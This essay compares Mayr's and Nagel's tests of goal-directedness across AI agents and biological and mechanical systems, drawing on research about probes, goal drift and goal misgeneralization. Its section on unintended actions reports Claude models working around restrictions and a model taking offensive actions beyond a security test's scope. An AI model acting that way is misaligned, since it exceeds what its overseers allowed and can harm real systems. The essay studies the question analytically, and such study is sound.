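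Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the weights directly. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. The change improved how the network used its instructions without changing its goal. To test the blueprint, an experimenter could make the path-starting weights respond to some other kind of square and see whether the network then pushed boxes there. If it did, and still planned as well as before, those weights would be the dial that sets its goal.

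The goal in these weights differs slightly from the one in the training code, which subtracted 0.1 points for every step. The activity for a planned path doesn't weaken as the path gets longer, which it would if it represented that penalty. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter path connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. The difference is harmless here, but it means an investigator can't infer a network's goal from its training code alone.

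### Prompts and open programs

The Sokoban network has the same goal in every run, whereas a language model can repair software in one run and plan a holiday in the next. The language model's weights are more like one of Mayr's open programs. Training gives the model a general ability to carry out requests, and the prompt supplies the request, much as a gosling's experience determines what it follows.

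The comparison is imperfect, because the gosling keeps its memory of Lorenz, while a prompt affects only the run in which it appears. Further training is more like imprinting, since it changes the weights themselves. For a prompted agent, Mayr would have to say that the program consists of the weights and the prompt together, both of which exist before the agent's first action. The prompt may even contain a blueprint in plain English, although it would have no effect without weights that respond to it.

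Researchers have also looked for goals and plans in the activity of language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they might choose each word only as they reach it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter definition of planning. Part of the model's activity must encode a later word, and suppressing that activity must also change at least one word in between.

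Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a simple example in the Qwen-3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. In models that plan, activity representing the word "accountant" causes the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it. A representation that is already present causes both words, so the later word doesn't cause the earlier one. Mayr's answer to the problem of backward causation has the same structure. The ability to plan increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the large models often identified a rhyme before reaching it, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

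Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent with an explicit goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They fitted probes to the model's internal activity just before it began to reason in writing. The probes identified what was in each square with about 70 percent accuracy. The goal position they predicted was off by less than two steps on average, even on 15-by-15 grids.

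About 58 percent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the probes' map had been accurate, so many of them may have come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. A different probe, applied after the written reasoning, predicted the agent's next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A probe applied before the reasoning correctly predicted all of the next five moves 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent (0.25⁵) for random guessing.

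The causal evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. This affected the agent's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the map symbols or just before the answer. Replacing it in one layer at the positions where the probes had worked made no difference.

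The information that the probes found might therefore be a by-product, like the sound of the heart. It might also be stored in so many places that changing it in one place has no effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction between activity that a probe can read a plan from and activity that shapes the output. Only the second kind could be part of a program, because Mayr required a program to control the process.

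Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues suggests that the prompt doesn't supply all of an agent's goals. They put a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys are useful in games. If so, its weights contribute tendencies that can compete with the goal in the prompt.

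### How far researchers can read weights

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their analysis of weights, which applies to every input, with the explanations in a 2025 study of language models by Jack Lindsey and others, which hold only for the prompts examined. Mayr's test requires an analysis of the weights, because a program has to exist before the network runs. Such an analysis is still mostly not possible for large models.

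Some leading research groups have stopped making a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks their main aim. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, had long worked toward this goal. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

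One of Lindsey's reasons is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the relevant evidence is therefore in the model's activity, which researchers have made more progress in studying.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

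The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so the researchers checked such findings by other methods. Even a perfect description would show only what was happening in the model at one moment. If the same goal appeared in many runs, an investigator could infer that the weights were responsible. But that would be like inferring a bird's program from its behavior, and Mayr already had that kind of evidence.

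Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful about reading the network itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that individual units in language models are easier to describe than most of the field had thought, and that the descriptions help predict when a unit will be active. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) reports in a response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that removing the weakest 92 percent of unit activations raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent. The blogger adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

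Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues for the working hypothesis that a network's own units are its natural building blocks. If he is right, searching weights for a blueprint will become much easier, but describing the units is only the first step. Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of their network's 96 channels, but they still had to trace the weights between channels to learn how the network made its plans lead to targets.

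### What would count against the claim

The claim that trained weights are a program is worth making only if some results would count against it. One would be that nobody can change a network's goal without also destroying its skill. If the weights had no division like the one between a thermostat's setting and its rule, calling all of them a blueprint would be like calling a whole valley the blueprint of its river's course. The Sokoban network seems to have this division, but changing its path-starting weights would be a better test than any experiment so far.

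A network whose behavior came from many separate habits that happened to produce the same result during training would also count against the claim. The maze network may be partly like this, since nearby cheese attracts the mouse more than distant cheese does. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. Mayr could accept several goals, as long as each had its own specification in the weights. But if an investigator had to add a new goal every few mazes to explain the mouse's behavior, it would be more accurate to call them habits.

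For language models, the most important question is whether the goal information that probes find affects what the model does. If further experiments change that information thoroughly and the agent behaves as before, the information isn't a blueprint. If a model pursued only the goals in its prompts, its weights would be like a general-purpose computer, and the prompt would contain the blueprint. That would count against the weights being a program, but not against the agent as a whole having one. The useless key is some evidence that GPT-OSS-20B isn't like this, but 17 percent of runs in a simple grid is little evidence about agents in general.

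## Testing AI agents by Nagel's criteria

An investigator can apply Nagel's test to an agent without having to find a goal in its weights. The test is easier to run on software than on an embryo because the investigator can start the same agent from the same state hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

For an agent, the procedure might go like this:

1. Choose a goal state, G, that she can check without asking the agent, such as a file containing a certain number.
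2. Run the agent many times in its usual conditions, and record how often it reaches G and by what path.
3. Change the starting point.
4. Block the usual route, but leave another one open.
5. Disturb the run midway, for example by undoing some of the agent's work.
6. Repeat all this with a simpler system, such as a fixed script, to learn how often G comes about anyway.

Changing the start and blocking the route test for plasticity, and the disturbance midway tests for persistence.

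### An invented example

Suppose an office agent has to write a company's total sales for the year in a spreadsheet. Twelve monthly files contain the sales figures, and a summary file gives their total. The usual route is to copy the total from the summary. An investigator tests two agents, A and B, and a script that opens the summary at a fixed location, copies the total and stops. The table gives the number of successes in 100 runs. All the figures are invented.

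| Condition | Agent A | Agent B | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Files in a different folder | 95 | 91 | 0 |
| Summary file missing | 82 | 24 | 0 |
| Total erased midway | 88 | 30 | 0 |
| Separate task: add up the monthly files | 86 | 88 | – |

In the usual conditions, the script does best, but it fails as soon as anything changes. This confirms that the changes are real disturbances, because carrying on as before no longer leads to G. Agent A copes with all the changes. When the summary is missing, it writes a short program to add up the monthly files in 60 of its 82 successful runs and uses the spreadsheet's sum function in the other 22, so it has at least two ways of replacing the missing number.

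Agent B behaves much like Agent A until the summary disappears. The last row shows that it can add up the monthly files when that is its whole task, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. It may not have realized that adding the files would give the total. The investigator could check this by asking it to list ways to find the total.

She should also consider that the agent's goal may be for the spreadsheet to contain whatever number the summary gives. The same number satisfies both goals as long as the summary is correct. If she makes the summary out of date, tells the agent, and it still copies the old number, entering the correct total was probably not its goal.

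### Actions and surroundings

Nagel's third requirement, orthogonality, applies here to the agent's next action and the state of its surroundings. The office agent meets it easily because, whatever the files contain, an experimenter can disconnect the model and send any command in its place, such as one that writes a wrong total. The model links the files to the next command as a governor links an engine's speed to its steam valve, and different weights would link them differently.

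In a simulation, the simulation's code takes the place of natural law. A marble in a video game fails if the code determines the pull on it at every position. A simulated mouse steered by a network passes, because the code allows any move from any square.

But the script and a network with random weights also pass. Orthogonality may exclude marbles, but it does little to distinguish one agent from another, so that distinction has to rest on plasticity and persistence.

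Suppose a language model makes a single text prediction. It reads "The capital of France is", outputs "Paris" and stops. An investigator can reword the prompt and check whether the answer stays the same, which is a little like testing for plasticity. She can't test for persistence, because nothing happens after the output that could take the system away from G or bring it back. A model running in a loop, by contrast, can correct mistakes it made at earlier steps.

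The difference isn't quite that sharp, because a model writing a long answer reads its own earlier words. An experimenter can insert a false step into a calculation and see whether the model corrects it. The text so far then acts as the surroundings. But she can't choose the words the model is about to output as G, because the action and the state would then be one variable, which can't be set independently of itself.

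### Scoring behavior by how well a goal predicts it

The same difficulty appears in a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps to predict what the system does. The measure compares predictions that assume a goal with random guessing:

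MEG = max E[Σ (log q(d) − log(1/n))].

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". At each decision, d is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and q(d) is the probability that a goal-based prediction gives to d. The formula adds up the differences over all the decisions, averages the total over the system's behavior (E), and takes the highest score any goal-based prediction achieves (max). Each prediction assumes a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, so the measure also covers clumsy pursuit of a goal.

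Suppose a mouse's cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction assigns probability 0.8 to the cheese's side and 0.2 to the other. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, unless the investigator added a minus sign for behavior that does worse than chance.

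MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. A program that only forecasts the weather therefore scores zero for the goal of making tomorrow sunny, however good its forecasts are. They also show that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, because some such goal always fits those actions exactly. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

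A test of the measure used a small simulated world, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8. With goals of two, three and four squares, the scores were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness because more kinds of behavior would reach it. Nagel's criteria have the same problem when a goal is vague.

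MacDermott and colleagues also had a program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The score then stayed between 32 and 36 for all four goals. The agent always went to the nearest squares of a wide goal, so a narrower goal fitted its behavior better than the official one, which a test of the official goal alone would not have shown.

In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When 10 percent were random, its score for the official goal was only 2.4. This is probably because serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, are rarer than harmless ones in the goal-based predictions but equally common among random moves. Anyone combining this measure with Nagel's test would have to leave out the moves they forced on the agent. Otherwise, these disturbances would lower the agent's score even if it recovered from every one.

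A more basic limitation is that the measure covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. The office script would score well as long as nobody moved the summary file. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behavior, but they leave this to future work, whereas Nagel's procedure already includes such changes.

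### Weak ability and weak goal-directedness

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time may simply have a poor sense of smell. It gets a lower score than a perfect mouse either way, although it may be pursuing the cheese just as consistently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

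goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result for its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In the invented example, the separate adding task gives a rough estimate of what each agent could do without the summary file. If random actions never produce the total, agent A scores 82/86, or 0.95, and agent B scores 24/88, or 0.27.

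Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent of the block's height. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so averaging four readings of an 8-centimeter block reduces the error from 0.8 centimeters to 0.4.

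To estimate each model's ability, the researchers first had it measure the height of one block as a separate task. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. Most models did worse than predicted. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

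Everitt and colleagues tested whether the length of the conversation explained the result, since language models can become less accurate in long conversations. They led three Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation.

Two other tasks come closer to Nagel's idea of persistence. In one, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. No model completed the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild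 more, with the exception of the Gemini models.

If a model doesn't know how the parts of a task fit together, its planning problem will look like weak goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. A model trained to keep its answers short, for instance, would take fewer readings, much as an animal saves energy. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores reveal little about current agents, but the method still applies.

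Arghal and colleagues, whose probes of GPT-OSS-20B found a rough map of the grid, also tested the model's behavior. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, which suggests limited ability rather than a missing goal. The researchers then reflected and rotated 300 grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on one familiar layout.

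When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that it can take a detour, although the prompt had explained what keys and doors do. In other grids, two routes were equally short but one had a useless key on it, and the agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. Its success rate was 71 percent with the key and 76 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The procedure also records the path because the success rates alone would hardly have shown that the key attracted the agent.

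### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent that pursues its goal at first may later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter it received money to invest, and news and emails that favored the other goal. Someone might complain about the fund's results, for example, but no one ordered the agent to change its goal.

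The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They counted an increase in the share as zero drift. They ran each condition with 20 different random settings.

Four models from 2024 drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it simply stated that the goal was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt said that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. The same model can therefore look persistent or not, depending on how firmly the prompt states G.

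Arike and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring the agent to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, as a means to its main goal, and then switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models failed more often by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

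The agents may have drifted because the original instruction was by then far back in the conversation. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. They conclude that the models were partly copying the pattern of their own past behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive.

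In a test of persistence, an agent that buys low-emission stocks every quarter despite hostile emails may be pursuing its goal or only repeating its earlier behavior. The switch distinguishes between these explanations because the agent must change its behavior to keep to its main goal, as Nagel's definition requires.

Newer models do much better in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 quarters in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then started these models in a worse position, by having each take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. They measured drift in each quarter as

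drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks)/total money.

This measure is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike the earlier measure, it can return to 0 if the agent corrects its course. The experiment is close to Nagel's procedure because it puts the system outside G and tests whether the system returns.

Many of the models didn't recover. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason in writing before acting mostly kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others identified the correct goal and invested their new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

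A misunderstanding of the task may explain part of this. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. With the vaguer prompt, a model might have taken its goal to be investing new money well, which it did. For most of the other models, the clearer prompt made little difference.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the prompt after 15 quarters without announcing it, which is like turning a thermostat's dial. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually continued with the old one. Someone who looked only at the later quarters might have called these two models remarkably persistent. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched, which suggests that the standard version was following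 the pattern of its earlier moves.

### The coin at the end of the level

In all these experiments, the prompt stated the goal. Agents that learn a goal only from rewards present a harder problem. The best-known early example is from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to cross a level full of obstacles and collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

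The rewards couldn't have distinguished the two goals. Let R be 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise, and R′ be 1 if it reaches the end and 0 otherwise. On every training level R = R′, so the agent would have scored the same whichever goal it was learning. The mouse that headed for the top right of its maze was trained in a similar way.

Langosco and colleagues separated this kind of failure from lack of skill by looking at how each run ended. They counted a run as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck, and as pursuit of the wrong goal if it missed the coin but reached the end. By Nagel's test, the agent is directed at the end of the level, because it gets past various obstacles to reach it and doesn't turn aside for the coin when the coin is moved. The developers' intention that it collect coins doesn't affect this conclusion.

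Counting coins alone could have led to the opposite conclusion, that the agent was looking for coins. In a later study, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept moving right past coins that it had missed.

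Varying the coin's position during training solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that it made the agent pursue the coin more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that modest variation could be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But varying the position removed only the ambiguity the researchers had noticed. If all the coins were yellow, for example, the rewards would still not distinguish collecting coins from collecting yellow things.

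### Reports of unintended actions

Outside experiments, the instructions may leave the goal unclear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and systems. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this behavior "persistence", which is also Nagel's word. It judged that the cases had minimal effects.

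Whether this is persistence in Nagel's sense depends on the goal G. If G is completing the task, the restriction is an obstacle and Claude compensated for it. If G is completing the task within the rules, Claude failed to reach G, and stopping would at least have followed the rules. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated what was allowed. That would fit an agent pursuing a vaguely described task at least as well as one pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

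Reports like this can show that a behavior happens outside purpose-built tests, and that an agent can find another route when the usual one is closed. But readers can't tell from them how common the behavior is, because a collection of incidents leaves out the times when the agent met a restriction and stopped. Anthropic also withheld details to protect the organizations involved, so outsiders can't reproduce the cases.

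Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent. This range does not apply to ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards are different.

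To find out why an agent acted as it did, investigators have to change something and run it again. In September 2026 Anthropic did this with a record of one of several earlier security incidents, editing it to point more clearly to real systems instead of simulated ones. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that its actions were more likely to do real harm, but it still took offensive actions. This counts against the explanation that it went ahead only because it thought the situation was unreal. The models in the earlier incidents never left the assigned exercise for another project, and they sometimes tried to stop, so there was little sign of a goal unrelated to the task.

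A fuller test would give an agent the same task many times, varying whether the restriction is present and whether the instructions clearly say that stopping is acceptable. If the agent stopped when told this, it probably went around the restriction earlier because it misunderstood what it was supposed to do. If it understood the statement and still went around the restriction, finishing the task would be the better candidate for G.

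## Comparing the two tests on the same systems

Mayr asks what starts and guides a process, while Nagel asks how a system responds to disturbance. The table applies both tests to nine systems. "Stated" means the author gave the verdict himself, for that case or for a class that includes it. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from his criteria. Some of Mayr's verdicts on machines have dates because he changed his mind about artifacts.

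| System | Mayr's verdict | Nagel's verdict | What decides each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No goal (inferred) | No goal (stated) | Mayr: natural laws and the shape of the bowl account for its path. Nagel: its position fixes the pull on it. |
| Clock | Goal in 1974 (stated); mere analog from 1992 (inferred) | No goal (inferred) | Mayr: prearranged parts make it strike on the hour. Nagel: it doesn't correct a wrong time. |
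| Thermostat | Mere analog from 1992 (inferred) | Goal (inferred) | Mayr: it is an artifact, and its owner chooses the temperature. Nagel: the heater makes up for cold weather. |
| Knee jerk | No goal (stated) | No goal (stated) | Mayr: it seems a useless property of certain nerves. Nagel: it lacks persistence. |
| Swimming bacterium | Goal (inferred) | Goal, weakly pursued (inferred) | Mayr: inherited machinery guides the swimming. Nagel: the cell makes up for being knocked off course. |
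| Developing tadpole | Goal (stated) | Goal (stated) | Mayr: a program in the egg guides development. Nagel: development makes up for disturbances. |
| Chess program | Goal in 1961 (stated, for programmed computers); mere analog from 1992 (inferred) | Goal, if it searches for its moves (inferred) | Mayr: it has coded instructions, but people wrote them. Nagel: it adjusts to its opponent's moves. |
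| Language model producing one reply | Unclear (inferred) | Mostly no goal (inferred) | Mayr: it is uncertain whether its weights contain a blueprint. Nagel: it can correct nothing after the reply ends. |
| Language-model agent in a loop | Unclear (inferred) | Goal, where it recovers from disturbances (inferred) | Mayr: the same uncertainty about its weights. Nagel: it can observe a setback and act again. |

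### A bacterium in a chemical gradient

Okasha explains Mayr's view with examples that include a bacterium whose movement has the goal of reaching an area with more oxygen. The bacterium is a good case for comparing the tests because biologists know nearly every step between what it detects and how it swims. They know the most about *E. coli*'s attraction to certain amino acids and sugars.

An *E. coli* cell is about 2 micrometers long. It swims by rotating several long filaments, each with a motor at its base. When the motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles and ends up facing a new, largely random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

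The cell can approach the attractant only by delaying its next tumble when conditions are improving, so it has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a solution with a higher or lower concentration of attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so the cells had no gradient to follow and could respond only to the change over time. After a rise they swam smoothly for a while, and after a fall they tumbled more, before returning to normal in both cases.

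In *E. coli*, the comparison works like this:

1. Receptor proteins, mostly at the ends of the cell, bind molecules of the attractant.
2. When few molecules are bound, the receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate travels to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another protein soon removes the phosphate, which keeps the signal up to date.
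4. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, and the run lasts longer.
5. Meanwhile, other enzymes add small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually makes CheA active again. If CheA becomes too active, they remove tags faster than they add them.

The tags change slowly, so they act as a record of the concentration a few seconds ago. In a simplified model, let a be the activity of CheA, a₀ its normal level and m the number of tags. Then

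rate of change of m = k(a₀ − a),

where k is a positive constant. The number of tags stops changing only when a = a₀. In a uniform solution, strong or weak, the cell therefore ends up tumbling at its normal rate and is ready to detect the next change.

Even a small bias in the length of runs can move the cell up the gradient. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometers per second, and its runs average 1.2 seconds toward the attractant and 1 second away. One run each way takes it 24 micrometers forward and 20 back, so it gains 4 micrometers, or twice its length, in a little over 2 seconds.

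By Nagel's test, the cell has the goal of reaching a higher concentration. Collisions with water molecules can turn it well off course within about ten seconds. If it is then heading away from the attractant, it tends to tumble sooner than if it were still heading toward it. This corrects its course only on average, which fits the very low persistence that Lee and McShea measured. The cell also meets the orthogonality requirement. A mutant without CheY hardly ever tumbles, whatever the concentration, so the link between concentration and tumbling depends on how the cell is organized.

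Under Nagel's test, the cell has a second goal of keeping CheA at its normal activity. This resembles the case of the thermostat's metal strip, except that the strip and the air settle together, whereas a cell in a uniform solution restores its CheA activity without getting any closer to more attractant.

Mayr's test gives a less definite answer. The proteins are material, exist before the swim and guide it, and the cell inherits the instructions for making them. But it is hard to identify the blueprint. The normal activity a₀ resembles a stored value, but it specifies how often to tumble, not where to go. The receptor is a better candidate because its shape determines which substances attract the cell. Biologists have altered the receptor for the amino acid aspartate so that *E. coli* responds strongly to related substances that had little effect before. This is close to turning a thermostat's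 dial, since the destination changes while the rest of the machinery stays the same.

If the receptor counts as a blueprint, it specifies a chemical rather than food. *E. coli* also swims toward methylaspartate, which it can't use as food. Getting food is probably the function of the behavior, but an observer who called it the goal would be going beyond what the machinery or the behavior supports.

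The tests can give different results when an experimenter prevents the cell from swimming. Researchers sometimes glue a cell to a glass slide by one of its filaments, so that the motor spins the whole cell. When they add attractant, the cell spins counterclockwise for longer, as if it were extending a run. For Mayr, the glued cell is still goal-directed because the same program is operating, even though it fails to reach its goal. For Nagel, the cell isn't directed at a higher concentration, because no change in the motor can bring it to one. He could appeal to what the cell would do if released, but he would then face the difficulties about hypothetical behavior that Scheffler raised with his examples of the dog and the cat.

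Hennig gives a reason not to conclude that the bacterium has no goal just because its mechanism is simple. If an observer can describe a process as directed at an end without assuming any explanation of it, then no later explanation should make the description false. This argument supports Nagel but not Mayr, whose classification already includes an explanation.

### Clocks

A striking clock separates having a program from being able to compensate. Suppose the clock is right at noon and someone turns it back ten minutes. It will now strike one o'clock ten minutes late, and it will stay ten minutes slow until someone resets it. The notched wheel that controls the striking still works perfectly. Mayr's 1974 test therefore gives the clock a goal, because it asks only what guides the striking. Nagel's test doesn't, because nothing in the clock responds to the error. (Some clocks have pendulums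 that correct for changes in temperature, and these would pass for that one disturbance.)

An ancient clock shows the reverse. According to *The Things We Do*, the first documented device with feedback control was a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria designed in the third century BC. Such a clock measures time by how much water has run into a vessel, so it needs a steady flow. But water runs out of a tank more slowly as the tank empties, at a speed proportional to √h, where h is the depth of water above the outlet. When the depth falls from 40 centimeters to 10, the flow halves, and the clock counts only half an hour for every hour.

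In the usual reconstruction, Ktesibios solved this problem with a float. When the water in the tank drops, the float sinks and lets more water in, which restores the depth. By Nagel's test, the tank has the goal of keeping its water level constant. Mayr would have trouble finding a program in it, because the float has a shape and a position but no coded instructions. But even this clock doesn't have the goal of showing the right time, because it stays slow if someone scoops water out of the measuring vessel.

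A modern radio-controlled clock has both a program and the ability to compensate. It receives a time signal, compares this with its own time and corrects the difference, so it recovers when someone sets it wrong.

The thermostat in the table is closer to Ktesibios's tank than to the striking clock. Nagel's test requires only that the room's temperature recover in cold weather, as the calculation for a room at 20 degrees showed. Mayr's test depends on what set the temperature, which in this case was the owner. Mayr and Nagel could agree on every fact about the thermostat and still classify it differently.

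### Chess programs

Two chess programs can differ in the same way as the clocks. The first always plays White and has a fixed list of four moves, known as Scholar's mate, which bring out the queen and a bishop and capture the pawn next to the black king. Against a careless beginner, this is checkmate. But if Black moves a pawn into the queen's path on the third move, the queen can't reach that pawn next to the king, and the program has no other move to try.

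The second program searches. It considers each move it could make and each reply its opponent could make, and scores the resulting positions. Since it expects the opponent to choose the reply that is worst for it, it values each move by its lowest score:

value of a move = minimum score over the opponent's replies.

Suppose move A could lead to scores of 9 or −3, and move B to 1 or 2. The program values each move by its lowest score, −3 for A and 1 for B, so it plays B. Real programs apply the same principle but look much further ahead. After every reply, the program recalculates from the new position.

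Both programs consist of coded instructions that exist before the game. In 1961 Mayr said that a programmed computer can act purposefully, and he made no exception for one with a fixed list of moves. The searching program fits his later requirement of a blueprint better, because its scoring rule specifies what counts as a good result. This rule is separate from the search, so a programmer who reverses the sign of every score gets a program that searches just as thoroughly for a way to lose. The fixed list has no separate part that specifies a good result.

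Nagel's test separates the programs more directly. An investigator can play an unexpected reply, or take one of the program's pawns off the board, and see whether the program still works toward checkmate. The searching program does, within limits, since a stronger opponent will beat it. The program that follows a fixed list fails at the first disturbance. Nagel's test therefore depends on how a program works, not on whether a system has one.

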